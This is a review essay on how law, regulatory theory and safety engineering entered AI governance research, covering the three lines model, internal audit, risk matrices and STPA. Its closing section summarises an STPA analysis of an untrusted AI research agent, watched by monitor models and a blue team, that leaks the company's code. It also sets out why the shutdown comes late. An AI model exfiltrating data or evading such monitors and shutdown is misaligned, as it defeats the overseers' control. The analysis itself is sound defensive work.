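# How law, regulatory theory and safety engineering re-entered AI governance research after 2021

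## The source disciplines, and AI governance research up to 2021

AI governance research studies the rules, institutions and company practices that should steer the development and use of advanced AI. It became a distinct field in the 2010s, and in its first years it made little use of two older bodies of scholarship on dangerous industries, regulatory theory and safety science. Regulatory theory draws on law, political science and economics to study how governments and firms design, enforce and evade rules. Safety science studies why accidents happen in complex technical organisations and how people prevent them. From 2021, lawyers, regulatory theorists and safety engineers began to work on frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. They brought tools such as the three lines model, which divides a company's risk work among business managers, risk overseers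 and internal auditors, and the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting.

### Regulatory theory

By the 1980s, regulators and scholars disagreed about why companies obey rules that cost them money. Some held that companies comply only under threat of tough sanctions, others that gentle persuasion works. Ayres and Braithwaite (1992) argued in *Responsive Regulation* that both sides were right some of the time, often about the same executive, who has a profit-seeking self and a law-abiding self. Persuasion alone fails because the profit-seeking self exploits it, while punishment alone insults people who were trying to do the right thing and teaches an industry to fight its inspectors in court.

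Ayres and Braithwaite proposed a tit-for-tat strategy, in which the regulator starts out cooperative, punishes the firm when it cheats, and forgives it when it complies again. They drew partly on game theory, where the political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains by cheating a cooperative partner but both do badly if both cheat. They also drew on Braithwaite's fieldwork among drug companies, coal mines and nursing homes. Because the two lines of argument made very different assumptions about what motivates firms, Ayres and Braithwaite took the fact that both supported tit-for-tat as a sign that the policy was robust.

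To play tit-for-tat, a regulator needs sanctions of varying severity, which Ayres and Braithwaite arranged in an enforcement pyramid. In their example, an inspector starts with persuasion and escalates through a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution and a temporary shutdown to the permanent loss of the firm's licence. Most cases should end at the bottom. The middle steps matter as much as the top one, because an agency that can only take a television station off the air can hardly ever use that power, as the station's owners know.

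A second pyramid covers whole industries. It begins with self-regulation and rises to detailed government rules with automatic punishment. The step above self-regulation is "enforced self-regulation", in which each firm writes its own rules, a public body ratifies them, and the state enforces them if the firm does not. Ayres and Braithwaite also saw that friendly regulators are easy to capture, and proposed including citizen groups in regulatory negotiations as a check.

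Some of the field's evidence casts doubt on the deterrent value of the severe sanctions at the top of the pyramid. For *Testing an Expected Utility Model of Corporate Deterrence*, Braithwaite and Makkai interviewed 410 chief executives of small organisations in the nursing home sector and compared their answers with official compliance records. The perceived chance of detection predicted compliance to some extent, but the perceived chance and severity of punishment did not. Nursing home regulators had only a narrow range of sanctions, so the study is weak evidence about the effect of very severe ones. Still, it fits with Braithwaite's later summary, *Responsive regulation*, which treats flexible listening as more fundamental than the pyramid.

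### Safety science

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) lists engineering, human factors within teams, organisational culture and safety argumentation among the field's research areas. Most of the field's vocabulary comes from three authors.

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote *Normal Accidents* (1984) after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, small failures combine in ways that operators cannot foresee or follow. In a tightly coupled system there is little slack, so trouble spreads before anyone can step in. Perrow held that extra safety devices may make things worse by adding complexity. James Reason, a psychologist, shifted attention in *Human Error* (1990) from the operator who makes the last mistake to the weaknesses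 that designers and managers had built in long before. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, treated accidents in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) as failures of control, which can occur even when every component works as specified. This view is central to system safety, the branch of safety engineering that treats safety as a property of the whole system, including its people and organisations.

Perrow concluded that society should give up some technologies, including nuclear power. Leveson disagrees, and thinks engineers can design for control if they analyse the whole system early enough.

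Leveson and Clark Turner's investigation of the Therac-25 shows what "property of the whole system" means in practice. The Therac-25 was a radiation therapy machine that massively overdosed six patients between 1985 and 1987. Its maker had reused software from an earlier machine, the Therac-20, but dropped that machine's hardware interlocks. One of the fatal software flaws was also in the Therac-20, where the interlocks had stopped the beam and the flaw had only blown fuses. Years of safe use on the old machine were therefore no evidence that the code was safe on the new one.

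### Hazard, risk and the stages of risk management

Much of the shared vocabulary comes from two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. Their *Safety aspects* (2014), usually known as Guide 51, is written for people who draft safety standards. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", where harm covers injury to people and damage to property or the environment. Risk is the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Tolerable risk is the level of risk that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Safety is freedom from any risk above that level, so a product that counts as safe can still hurt someone.

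Writers on AI more often use the term "risk tolerance", meaning the amount of risk an organisation or society has decided to accept. Guide 51 has no entry for it. A company can set its own risk tolerance, whereas tolerable risk depends on what society will accept.

Suppose operators work with their hands near a press on 200 days a year. Each day there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the press closes unexpectedly, and half the time the operator pulls clear. The expected number of crushed hands is 200 × 0.0001 × 0.5 = 0.01 a year. If each one leads to 50 lost working days, probability times severity gives 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 lost days a year. Two small cuts a year, with a quarter of a day lost to each, also give 0.5. Few people would consider a crushed hand and two small cuts the same problem. Under Guide 51, a statement of tolerable risk has to cover both probability and severity, which a single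 product does not show separately.

ISO/IEC also rank the ways of reducing risk, with safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then instructions to the user. Suppose a redesign weakens the press so that an injury causes one lost day instead of 50. The risk falls to 0.01 lost days a year and stays there. A guard on the original press that prevents nine in ten injuries lowers the risk to 0.05, but only while the guard is in place. If operators remove it on one day in five, the risk is 0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.14. ISO/IEC say they rank the measures this way because experience shows that people bypass even well-designed guards and ignore instructions.

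The standard for managing risk across a whole organisation is ISO 31000, or ISO's *Risk management* (2018). Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, explain its stages, which run as follows for the press:

1. Scope, context and criteria: the company decides what it is examining and how much risk it will accept, say 0.1 lost days a year.
2. Risk identification: it lists what could go wrong, including crushed hands and cuts.
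3. Risk analysis: it works out likelihood and consequences, as in the sums above.
4. Risk evaluation: it compares the result with the criteria. Here 0.5 is too high.
5. Risk treatment: it changes something, and then checks what risk remains.

Consultation, monitoring and record-keeping go on throughout. The second, third and fourth stages together make up risk assessment.

The two standards define "risk" differently. In ISO 31000, risk is the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and the effect can be good or bad. A company that insures itself against injury claims has treated a risk to its own objectives, but the operator's hand is in as much danger as before. Ziosi and colleagues borrow the stages from ISO 31000 but give Guide 51 priority on content, and they leave out risk transfer and acceptance because neither reduces harm. ISO describes ISO 31000 as guidance that is unsuitable for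 certification.

### What AI governance research put first

The best single record of the young field is *AI Governance*, a research agenda by the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who directed the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In its annual report, GovAI (2018) called the field "in its infancy" and the agenda the most comprehensive attempt so far to introduce it. The agenda reflected the concerns of one community. Dafoe (2018) explained that it focused on extreme risks because its intended readers prioritised extreme stakes. Many of them were in the effective altruism movement, which looks for the ways of doing the most good. Other scholars, with different concerns, were writing about bias and automated decisions at the time.

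Dafoe divided the work into three clusters. The first, the technical landscape, was the foundation for the others. It covered how fast AI might advance, whether progress might come in a sudden jump, how to forecast it, and how hard it would be to make advanced systems safe. The second, politics, included inequality, surveillance, trade and international security, and Dafoe singled out the last as potentially the most important topic. The third, "ideal governance", covered the values and institutions that humanity would choose if it could cooperate, and Dafoe called it the least developed. The dangers motivating this work were lasting totalitarianism, war between great powers, superhuman systems whose goals diverge from human values, and a slow loss of values under competition.

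Ordinary regulation gets little attention. The word appears in one heading, "Public Opinion and Regulation", over a single paragraph that is mostly about how the public might react to AI and whether this could lead to hasty rules. Licensing, inspection and liability have no headings. The closest material is a passage on international bodies, which describes four models of increasing strength: an agency that sets safety standards, one that also verifies compliance, one that can enforce it, and one that controls the technology itself. These are designs for relations between states. There is no discussion of the inspector who has to decide whether to warn a company or fine it, the central figure in Ayres and Braithwaite.

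Safety science fared a little better. In a footnote on accidents in fast, tightly coupled systems, Dafoe cited Perrow and gave the example of the 2010 "flash crash", when automated trading briefly wiped about a trillion dollars off US markets. Another footnote cited Scott Sagan's study of near-accidents with nuclear weapons. Dafoe also listed norms and institutions that encourage risk reporting among the possible inputs to safety. But the agenda as a whole rests on a division of labour in which AI safety is the technical field, AI governance covers institutions, and the two together can cover all the work needed. Perrow, Reason and Leveson all explain accidents by how machines and organisations work together, so a researcher who took the division literally could not have placed their work in either field.

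The lists of useful expertise in Dafoe's agenda include economic modelling, forecasting, international relations, ethics, psychology and even neuroscience, but neither law nor safety engineering. Dafoe urged the field to learn from political scientists about designing institutions, and to recruit them, "rather than trying to reinvent good governance", but gave no similar advice about people who study regulators or accidents. Dafoe did say that the agenda was not comprehensive, and invited experts to write reviews of neglected topics.

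### Early exceptions, and four levels of uptake

Between 2018 and 2020, a few researchers applied ideas from these disciplines to AI. Matthijs Maas (2018) used Perrow's theory of normal accidents to argue that even narrow AI systems are prone to such accidents when they are opaque, networked and tightly coupled. Peter Cihon (2019) argued that international standards bodies could help countries coordinate on AI. Miles Brundage and many co-authors (2020) proposed ways for AI developers to make claims that outsiders can check, including third-party audits and the sharing of incident reports. Inioluwa Deborah Raji and colleagues (2020) designed an internal audit process for AI systems, drawing on audit practices in aerospace, medicine and finance. In a 2020 report from Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity, Will Hunt examined what AI developers could learn from aviation, which had been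 slow and careful in adopting AI for safety-critical tasks.

These works borrow to very different depths, a range that failure modes and effects analysis can illustrate. In this old engineering method, a team lists each way that each part of a system can fail, traces the effects, and ranks the failures for attention.

- **Word.** An AI company writes that it has "analysed failure modes". Nothing else need have changed.
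- **Citation.** The text refers to the engineering literature on the method.
- **Method.** Someone draws up the list, traces the effects and ranks the failures, and the result can alter a decision.
- **Participation.** Engineers who have done such analyses for aircraft or medical devices carry out the work, or at least review it.

Maas reached the level of citation and used the theory seriously. Raji and colleagues reached the level of method, since their audit process includes this analysis. Brundage's co-authors included Heidy Khlaaf, then at the safety engineering firm Adelard, so that paper had some participation, though it proposed mechanisms and did not carry out a hazard analysis. That case suggests the levels are not strictly ordered, since specialists can advise on a document in which nobody applies their methods, and amateurs can apply a method from a textbook.

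Citations are a poor guide to whether a paper uses another field's methods. Feakins and colleagues surveyed papers on safety cases for frontier AI and found that all of them drew on the safety-critical literature in some form, but that the research as a whole was moving well away from the techniques it was supposed to borrow. The reviewers belong to the source discipline and can be expected to value its methods. A method built for reactors may also need to change before it works for language models, so a departure from the original can be an improvement if someone gives a reason for it.

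## From 2021: corporate risk management and the three lines model

Dafoe's 2018 agenda did not list law among the useful kinds of expertise, but three years later a group of lawyers had their own agenda. The Legal Priorities Project, now the Institute for Law and AI, grew out of an effective altruism group at Harvard Law School. Christoph Winter led it, and its founders included Jonas Schuett, a legal scholar from Frankfurt who later did much of the work on risk management in AI companies. In *Legal priorities research*, Winter and colleagues (2021) argued that legal scholars should ask which problems matter most before choosing what to study, and that few do. Their four focus areas were AI, synthetic biology, institutional design and research about research. The group was small. Its 2022 annual report listed the equivalent of 3.6 full-time researchers and about $1.1 million in spending.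 Its founders came from effective altruism, as did many of Dafoe's intended readers, so this part of the legal work began with people inside the movement who had legal training.

In April 2021 the European Commission proposed the AI Act, which gave researchers a legal text to work on. Article 9 required providers of "high-risk" systems, such as software that filters job applications, to set up a risk management system. Providers had to identify and assess risks, then reduce them until the remaining risk "is judged acceptable" (quoted in *Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act*, 2023). The clause does not specify who makes that judgment or by what standard.

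Schuett (2022), in *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act*, found almost no earlier analysis of Article 9 and went through it paragraph by paragraph. Schuett reads the article as a backup for risks that remain after a provider has met the Act's other requirements. Much of the article seems to follow ISO/IEC Guide 51, including its ranking of ways to reduce risk. For a language model that produces toxic text, the provider would first fine-tune the model (train it further on selected examples), then add safety filters, and finally inform and train users.

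Article 9 binds the company as a whole but does not specify who inside it should manage risks and who should check their work. Schuett suggested three amendments. The first would add a passage on organisation that fits the three lines model. The second would require providers to evaluate whether their risk management system works, most obviously through internal audit. The third would state that the system exists to reduce risks to individuals, groups and society as well as to the provider. Without the third amendment, a company could interpret "risk" as ISO 31000 does, in relation to its own objectives.

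### The three lines

In a bank, the first line is the traders, lenders and managers who run the business. They take the risks, so they are responsible for managing them, and they report to the chief executive through the ordinary chain of command. The second line is specialists in risk, compliance and law. They help the first line and draft its policies, but they also monitor it and challenge its decisions. A chief risk officer usually leads them and reports to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee.

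The first two lines belong to management. The third line, internal audit, examines whether the other two are doing their jobs. Its head, the chief audit executive, reports to the board, typically through its audit committee, because most board members work part-time and depend on what the executives tell them. Schuett (2023) explained in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* that the chief risk officer reports how large the risks are, while the chief audit executive tells the board how far it can trust that report. External auditors and regulators are even more independent, but they see less of the company because they work outside it.

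The model's origins are unclear. Schuett (2022), in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, dates it to the late 1990s or early 2000s and mentions theories that trace it to the military, sport and quality control. The UK's Financial Services Authority referred to it by name in 2003. The model became popular after the financial crisis of 2007–08, when supervisors began recommending it to banks. In a 2015 survey of internal audit professionals in 166 countries, three quarters of those who knew the model said their organisation followed it.

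The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) published the best-known version in 2013 and revised it in July 2020, renaming the "three lines of defence" the "Three Lines Model". In its announcement, the IIA (2020) reasoned that decisions about risk are as much about seizing opportunities as about defence. According to the Chartered IIA's *Explained* (2020), the word "defence" had suggested controlling and avoiding risk. The revision also gave the board a larger place in the model and added six principles, and the IIA encouraged organisations to adapt the structure to their circumstances. This flexibility helps an AI company that is very unlike a bank. But the people whom a dangerous model might harm have no stake in the opportunities, and they would probably have preferred to keep the emphasis on defence.

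The philosopher Toby Ord applied the model to extreme risks before Schuett applied it to AI companies. *Proposal for a New 'Three Lines of Defence' Approach* (Ord, 2021), written during the coronavirus pandemic, recommended the model to the UK government. Eight small units inside departments, one of them for AI, would form the first line. A government Chief Risk Officer with a supporting office would form the second, and an independent National Extreme Risks Institute with 13 staff would form the third. Ord put the cost at £8.26 million a year, about half for the three lines and the rest for the first changes the Chief Risk Officer wanted to make.

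Ord presented this as industry best practice but changed one reporting line. The Institute would submit its recommendations to the Chief Risk Officer, who heads the second line, whereas a company's internal auditors report directly to the board. Ord partly compensated for this by having the head of the Institute chair an oversight committee to which the Chief Risk Officer would also report.

### The model in an AI company

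Schuett's paper on the three lines, which appeared as a preprint in December 2022, was the first detailed proposal for using the model in companies that develop AI. It distinguishes research labs such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind from large technology companies such as Microsoft and Meta, because the large companies already have risk and audit departments.

| Line | Research lab | Large technology company | Reports to |
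| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Research leads, up to the executive in charge of research | Product managers, up to the executive in charge of product development | Chief executive and board |
| Second | A new risk team, or people in other teams who take on the task, plus the lawyers | The existing risk and legal teams, with harm to society added to their duties | Chief executive and the board's risk committee |
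| Third | A new internal audit team, or at least one person | AI specialists inside the existing internal audit team | The board, typically its audit committee |

Some employees are hard to assign to a single line. Lawyers belong to the first line if they make the decisions that keep the company within the law, and to the second if they only advise. Schuett advised against using AI companies' technical safety, ethics and policy teams as the second line, although they look like a natural fit, because in practice these teams rarely see themselves as responsible for risk management.

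To see how a finding about a dangerous capability would pass through the three lines, suppose a company's safety policy requires extra safeguards for any model that completes at least 20 of 50 test tasks in computer hacking.

1. The research team tests a new model, which completes 17 tasks. The research lead records the result as below the threshold and proposes a release.
2. A risk specialist in the second line notices that the testers allowed one attempt per task, although a real attacker could try many times. The team repeats the test with ten attempts, and the model completes 26. The chief risk officer reports this to the chief executive and the board's risk committee, and the research team has to add safeguards before the release.
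3. Internal auditors later examine how the company tests its models. They find that the policy never fixed the number of attempts, and that the testers also used a single attempt for two earlier models that are already on sale. The chief audit executive tells the board's audit committee that those two results are unreliable.
4. The board instructs management to retest both models and rewrite the policy.

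The second line corrected one wrong result, and the auditors found out why it had happened and where else it might have. All of this depended on a risk specialist who knew enough about testing to ask about the number of attempts and had enough standing to get the test repeated.

### Internal audit

The term "internal audit" already had a looser meaning in AI research. Raji and colleagues, in *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (2020), used it for any audit of AI systems by a company's own staff. Schuett meant a permanent function within the company that is independent of senior management and answers to the board. An engineer who audits a colleague's system while both report to the same executive does an internal audit in Raji's sense but not in Schuett's.

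Schuett expected that auditors could find risk management practices that do not work, such as having the people who build a model also interpret its test results. Auditors could also check whether the company follows its frontier safety framework, which sets out how it will identify and limit severe risks. Some frameworks commit the company to pause development if its safeguards are inadequate. A pause would be very expensive, so the staff involved have a strong incentive to conclude that the safeguards are adequate.

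The second benefit was a better-informed board. Schuett pointed to OpenAI, whose board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023, reportedly because members felt that he had withheld important information. Schuett admitted that nobody can say whether an internal audit function would have changed anything. The third benefit was a trusted contact for whistleblowers, though internal auditors do not typically take on this role.

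Schuett also acknowledged that audits annoy people and can delay releases, and that executives often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors. He noted that few people know both AI and auditing, and that no audit methodology for frontier AI existed.

Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compared audits of the model itself, of the systems around it (access controls, monitoring, incident response) and of the company's decision-making. Audits of the model give the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but they cost the most and go out of date fastest, as people find new ways around the safeguards. Audits of decision-making are cheap and stay valid for longer. Gomez and colleagues put the gap between major model releases at roughly 110 days, which means about three releases would pass between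 yearly audits. They therefore recommended different frequencies for different kinds of audit.

*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) also proposes an internal audit team, in this case for a state-led project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), possibly under an inspector general, the official who audits a US federal agency from within.

### What experts thought of these practices in 2023

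In *Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance*, Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) asked experts what companies trying to build AGI (AI that reaches or exceeds human performance across a wide range of cognitive tasks) should do. They invited 92 people from AI companies, academia and civil society, and 51 replied. Respondents rated up to 50 statements on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The average rating was 1.39, and every statement had a positive mean.

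| Practice | Rank of 50 | Mean | Agree | "I don't know" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Risk assessment before deployment | 1 | 1.9 | 98.0% | 0% |
| Board risk committee | 26 | 1.4 | 81.1% | 10.8% |
| Chief risk officer | 27 | 1.4 | 78.9% | 10.5% |
| Third-party governance audits | 31 | 1.3 | 86.5% | 5.4% |
| Internal audit | 36 | 1.3 | 86.3% | 0% |
| Enterprise risk management | 44 | 1.0 | 56.9% | 25.5% |

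The respondents clearly wanted companies to assess risk. They were less enthusiastic about the corporate structures and processes for doing so, although the differences in the middle of the table are too small to mean much. Enterprise risk management, the practice of managing all of an organisation's risks under one framework, stood out because 13 of the 51 respondents answered "I don't know". This was the highest share for any practice, even though the statement gave ISO 31000 as an example. Schuett and colleagues suspected that many respondents did not know what the term meant, and regretted not explaining it better.

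I read this as a sign that the fields were still far apart. Schuett and colleagues had chosen respondents with a record in AGI safety and governance, and they recommended that later surveys include safety engineers and people from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They also asked which practices were missing from the list, and respondents suggested another 50, including the three lines of defence.

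### The case against the model

Banks have used the model longer than most organisations, and their record with it is poor. The UK Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, set up after the scandal over the rigging of the Libor interest rate, reported in 2013 that the three lines had encouraged a misplaced sense of security. Banks had blurred responsibilities, and staff in risk, compliance and audit lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the revenue.

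Schuett reviewed similar criticisms. The first line earns more by taking risks than by reducing them. The second line may be too close to the first to stay independent, or may lack the skill to challenge it. It may also not realize that it sees only what the first line chooses to show it. When several groups are responsible for a risk, each can assume another is dealing with it.

Practitioners have had trouble even deciding who belongs in which line. *The three lines of defence: a health warning*, an article on the trade site Risk.net, describes a London conference at which senior risk managers called the model both "perfect" and "hugely flawed". Everyone knew where to put a bond trader or an internal auditor, but information security and the risk specialists who sit inside business units were harder to place. In interviews reported in the magazine Enterprise Risk (2020), some people said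 that first-line staff did not think of themselves as a first line, and others worried that the first line knew much more than the second.

That last worry applies especially to frontier AI, because the people who understand a new model best are usually those who trained it. In the hacking example, a second line without its own testing expertise would have accepted the score of 17, and the board would have received a reassuring report approved by both the first and second lines.

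Schuett replied that these weaknesses are real but do not discredit the model as a whole. Its users have improved it over the years, and the rival versions with four or five lines are less popular and more complicated. Schuett argued that a company should ask how to implement the model effectively, because most of its effect depends on implementation. This is reasonable advice for a manager, but it makes the model hard to refute, because a defender can blame any failure on poor implementation.

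Some of this is an empirical question, but there is very little data. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether the three lines model reduces risk in any industry. The closest evidence concerns internal audit alone. One survey of 37 chief audit executives at multinational companies in Germany compared audited and unaudited units of the same company, and managers of the audited units perceived a greater decline in risk. The sample was small, and the survey measured only perceived risk. Other studies link internal audit to stronger internal controls and to better prevention and detection of fraud. A study of the 500 largest Danish companies linked first- and second-line practices to better financial performance, but that is weak evidence about harm to people outside the company.

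Schuett counted the past scandals as weak evidence against the three lines model and its popularity as weak evidence for it, noting that companies might keep using it out of habit. Better data from banks might still not show whether the model works for AI companies, which concentrate on research and whose products can cause a wider range of harms. Schuett's case for the model therefore rests on plausibility, as he acknowledges.

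### Use by AI companies

Schuett noted that Microsoft and Alphabet, the parent of Google DeepMind, both report having an internal audit function, but thought that audit teams at such companies often neglect the harm that AI could do to society. A 2024 version of Schuett's paper on internal audit found no public sign that any of the frontier developers themselves had an internal audit function, a chief risk officer or the three lines model. Schuett added that companies might have such structures without disclosing them, or under other names.

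Little had changed by December 2025. Gomez and colleagues found that developers paid outside groups to test particular models and obtained security certificates. The study found "little evidence", however, that anyone was checking company-wide governance or compliance with the frontier safety frameworks. By then the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI required signatories to assign responsibility for assurance about their risk management and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. Signatories can decide who provides that assurance and how, so a company can sign the Code without setting up an internal audit function.

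## From 2022: hazard analysis and the dispute over what safety means

A company that adopts the three lines model knows who should check for dangers, but the checkers still need a method for finding them. In the hacking example, the mistake was found because one specialist thought to ask how many attempts the testers had allowed. Safety engineers try to depend less on individual insight by using hazard analysis, a systematic search for the ways a system could cause harm. By 2022 a few of them were trying it on AI. They also began to argue with AI researchers about what "safety" means.

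### System safety comes to AI

Later papers on AI tend to cite Roel Dobbe's introduction to Leveson's work, *System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (2022). Dobbe, an engineer at Delft University of Technology, applied seven of Leveson's lessons to AI, starting with the lesson that a reliable system may still be unsafe. For example, software that predicts where crime will happen can work as specified and still harm people. Its developers can remove every bias they know how to measure, but if officers use the predictions to patrol neighbourhoods that they already police heavily, they will make more arrests there, and those arrests then become training data for the next version.

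Dobbe proposes instead analysing the software and the people and offices around it as one control system. Whoever controls a process needs a goal that includes safety constraints, a way to act, a way to observe what is happening, and an accurate understanding of how the process behaves. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, officials who used a risk classification system wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Dobbe found that the officials had a way to act but lacked the other three conditions. They worked from illegitimate inputs, did not understand what a false accusation does to a family, and had no safeguards against making one. A more accurate classifier would not have fixed the lack of understanding or safeguards.

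Another lesson is that probabilities may be a poor way to understand and communicate safety. Developers train most AI models to do well on an overall score. This makes bad outputs rarer without ruling any of them out, and the score doesn't show the particular situations in which they occur. Dobbe would rather state what must never happen and build fail-safes for when the model gets it wrong. Dobbe described large language models as "unsafe by design" because their flexibility makes it so hard to impose safety requirements on them. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) later made much the same complaint about the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review written for governments. The paper welcomed the review's acknowledgement of system safety but still found the dominant understanding of safety too technical.

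### A hazard analysis at OpenAI

OpenAI had already tried hazard analysis on a language model. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, which introduced its code-writing model Codex in July 2021, includes a short hazard analysis and cites Leveson. A year later, Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues published the method behind that analysis in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (2022). Khlaaf, a safety engineer, did this work while at OpenAI.

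The team began by testing what Codex could do. This reverses the usual order, because engineers who assess a pump or a braking system already know what it is for and how it fails. Codex coped with two or three interdependent variables but struggled with four or more, and it wrote poor code for programs that do several things at once. The team then listed hazards under headings such as applications, system design, law, and economic effects. It rated each for severity and probability, and looked up the combination in a grid:

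| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Catastrophic (1) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Critical (2) | Unacceptable | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review |
| Major (3) | Unacceptable | Undesirable | Undesirable | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review |
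| Minor (4) | Acceptable with review | Acceptable with review | Acceptable | Acceptable | Acceptable |

"Unacceptable" means that the company must stop and fix the problem at once. "Undesirable" means that upper management decides whether to accept the risk.

One sample entry concerns code that encodes bias, for instance by assuming that there are only two genders. The team rated it 2B, which is unacceptable. With controls such as usage policies, blocked completions and better documentation, the rating fell to 2C, and the decision passed to upper management. Whether work had to stop or could continue therefore depended on whether the team judged the hazard "probable" or "occasional". Khlaaf and colleagues used these words because they often lacked the data to calculate a probability.

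Another entry shows how awkward the grid can be. The hazard is that Codex helps malicious people build a weapons system. The team rated it 1E, catastrophic but improbable, because Codex could only handle narrow, tightly specified tasks. The listed controls limit how much a user can generate and restrict certain kinds of code, and they move the rating to 3E. This lowers the severity, although it is hard to see how a usage limit would make a finished weapon less deadly. The limit would make the weapon harder to build, but the probability rating was already the lowest on the scale. Both ratings fall in the same band, so the controls did not change the decision. The team did recognize that the "improbable" rating would not hold as models improved, and named continuous testing of the model's capabilities as the way to check it.

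### What practitioners made of the methods

While OpenAI's team was publishing its framework, other researchers asked practitioners whether they would use such methods. Between June and August 2022, Rismani, Shelby and colleagues interviewed 30 people at six companies who worked on the social and ethical risks of machine learning for *From plane crashes to algorithmic harm* (2022). Eleven were researchers, nine were analysts or advisers, eight were managers, and only two were engineers.

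The interviewers asked how these people managed risks, then introduced two methods. The first was a version of failure modes and effects analysis that multiplies scores for severity, likelihood and detection to rank failures. The second was Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts from the harm and looks at how people and machines control one another. Rismani and colleagues concluded from the answers that both methods could give structure to disjointed and inconsistent risk work but would be hard to fit into the industry's fast pace.

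The study recorded participants' first impressions after they heard a description of the methods. It did not measure whether using the methods finds more hazards. The sample also leaned towards people whose jobs focus on harm, and their colleagues on product teams might have been less receptive. In an earlier study with eight participants, Martelaro and colleagues were more pessimistic, concluding that existing hazard analysis tools could not readily support machine learning. Both studies found that the organisation was as much of an obstacle as the technology.

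### Ten techniques from other industries

Legal researchers in the field soon took an interest too. In *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett (2023) took techniques from a leading international standard on risk assessment and added others from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories. They kept ten that can handle harm to society and very unlikely but very bad events, and dropped those designed for the reliability of hardware or of people doing routine tasks.

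| Stage | Technique | What the team does | Grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Identification | Scenario analysis | Develops possible futures and looks for the risks in them | Recommended |
| Identification | Fishbone method | Works backwards from a risk to its sources | Recommended |
| Identification | Typologies and taxonomies | Sorts risks into categories, which can reveal missing ones | Strongly recommended |
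| Analysis | Causal mapping | Draws a map of causes and consequences | Recommended |
| Analysis | Delphi technique | Collects and combines expert forecasts | Strongly recommended |
| Analysis | Cross-impact analysis | Asks experts how events affect each other's likelihood | Encouraged |
| Analysis | Bow tie analysis | Diagrams a risk's causes, consequences and controls | Recommended |
| Analysis | STPA | Looks for ways in which controls could fail to keep a system safe | Encouraged |
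| Evaluation | Checklists | Answers standard questions before routine decisions | Encouraged |
| Evaluation | Risk matrices | Ranks risks by likelihood and consequence | Strongly recommended |

Koessler and Schuett said these techniques would be obvious to risk managers in other fields, and that this was intentional. They advised companies to use several at once, to assess risks before training a model and again before releasing it, and to make sure the results affect decisions. They also thought the ten techniques would be insufficient without testing models for dangerous capabilities.

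STPA, the technique system safety engineers value most, received the lowest of the three grades. The strongly recommended techniques are easier to start with, but they mostly organise what experts already suspect. For example, OpenAI's grid for Codex was a risk matrix, which could only rank hazards that somebody had thought of. STPA is supposed to help analysts identify hazards before they rank them.

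### STPA, step by step

Simon Mylius tried the method on frontier AI during a GovAI fellowship. His paper, *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025), analyzes a scenario in which an AI company uses an AI agent for its own research. The agent can read the company's code and browse the web, and nobody knows whether it is trustworthy. Two other models check its work, a human auditor inspects suspicious results, and a security team called the "blue team" maintains these controls and can shut the agent down.

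1. The analyst lists the losses that people want to avoid, and the hazards that could lead to them. In STPA a hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Here the loss is the company's intellectual property, and the hazard is that the agent transmits sensitive data to outsiders. Inverting the hazard gives a constraint, that the agent must not transmit such data.
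2. The analyst draws the control structure, which shows who or what can give commands to whom and what feedback they receive. One of the commands is the blue team's order to shut the agent down.
3. The analyst asks how each command could be unsafe. It could be missing, it could do harm when given, it could come at the wrong time, or it could last for the wrong length of time. For the shutdown, this means that the blue team fails to act while data is leaking, acts when nothing has leaked, acts too late, or keeps the agent switched off long after solving the problem.
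4. The analyst asks why each of these might happen. Mylius pursued the late shutdown. In this scenario the blue team detects an attempt to send out code but hesitates, because the agent is in the middle of high-priority research and competitors are close behind.

Mylius found four reasons why the company does not shut down the agent in time to stop the code from leaking. The company's business goals conflict with its security rules. The blue team wrongly believes it can let the agent finish its task under closer monitoring. Security staff lack the authority to insist on a shutdown when research managers resist. The people who decide underestimate how harmful a leak would be compared with a delay to the work.

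Mylius described remedies only in general terms, but each cause suggests a specific one. For instance, the company could let the blue team shut the agent down without asking the research managers, and then rehearse the shutdown. Testing the model would not lead anyone to this remedy, because the model behaves the same way whoever has the authority to shut it down.

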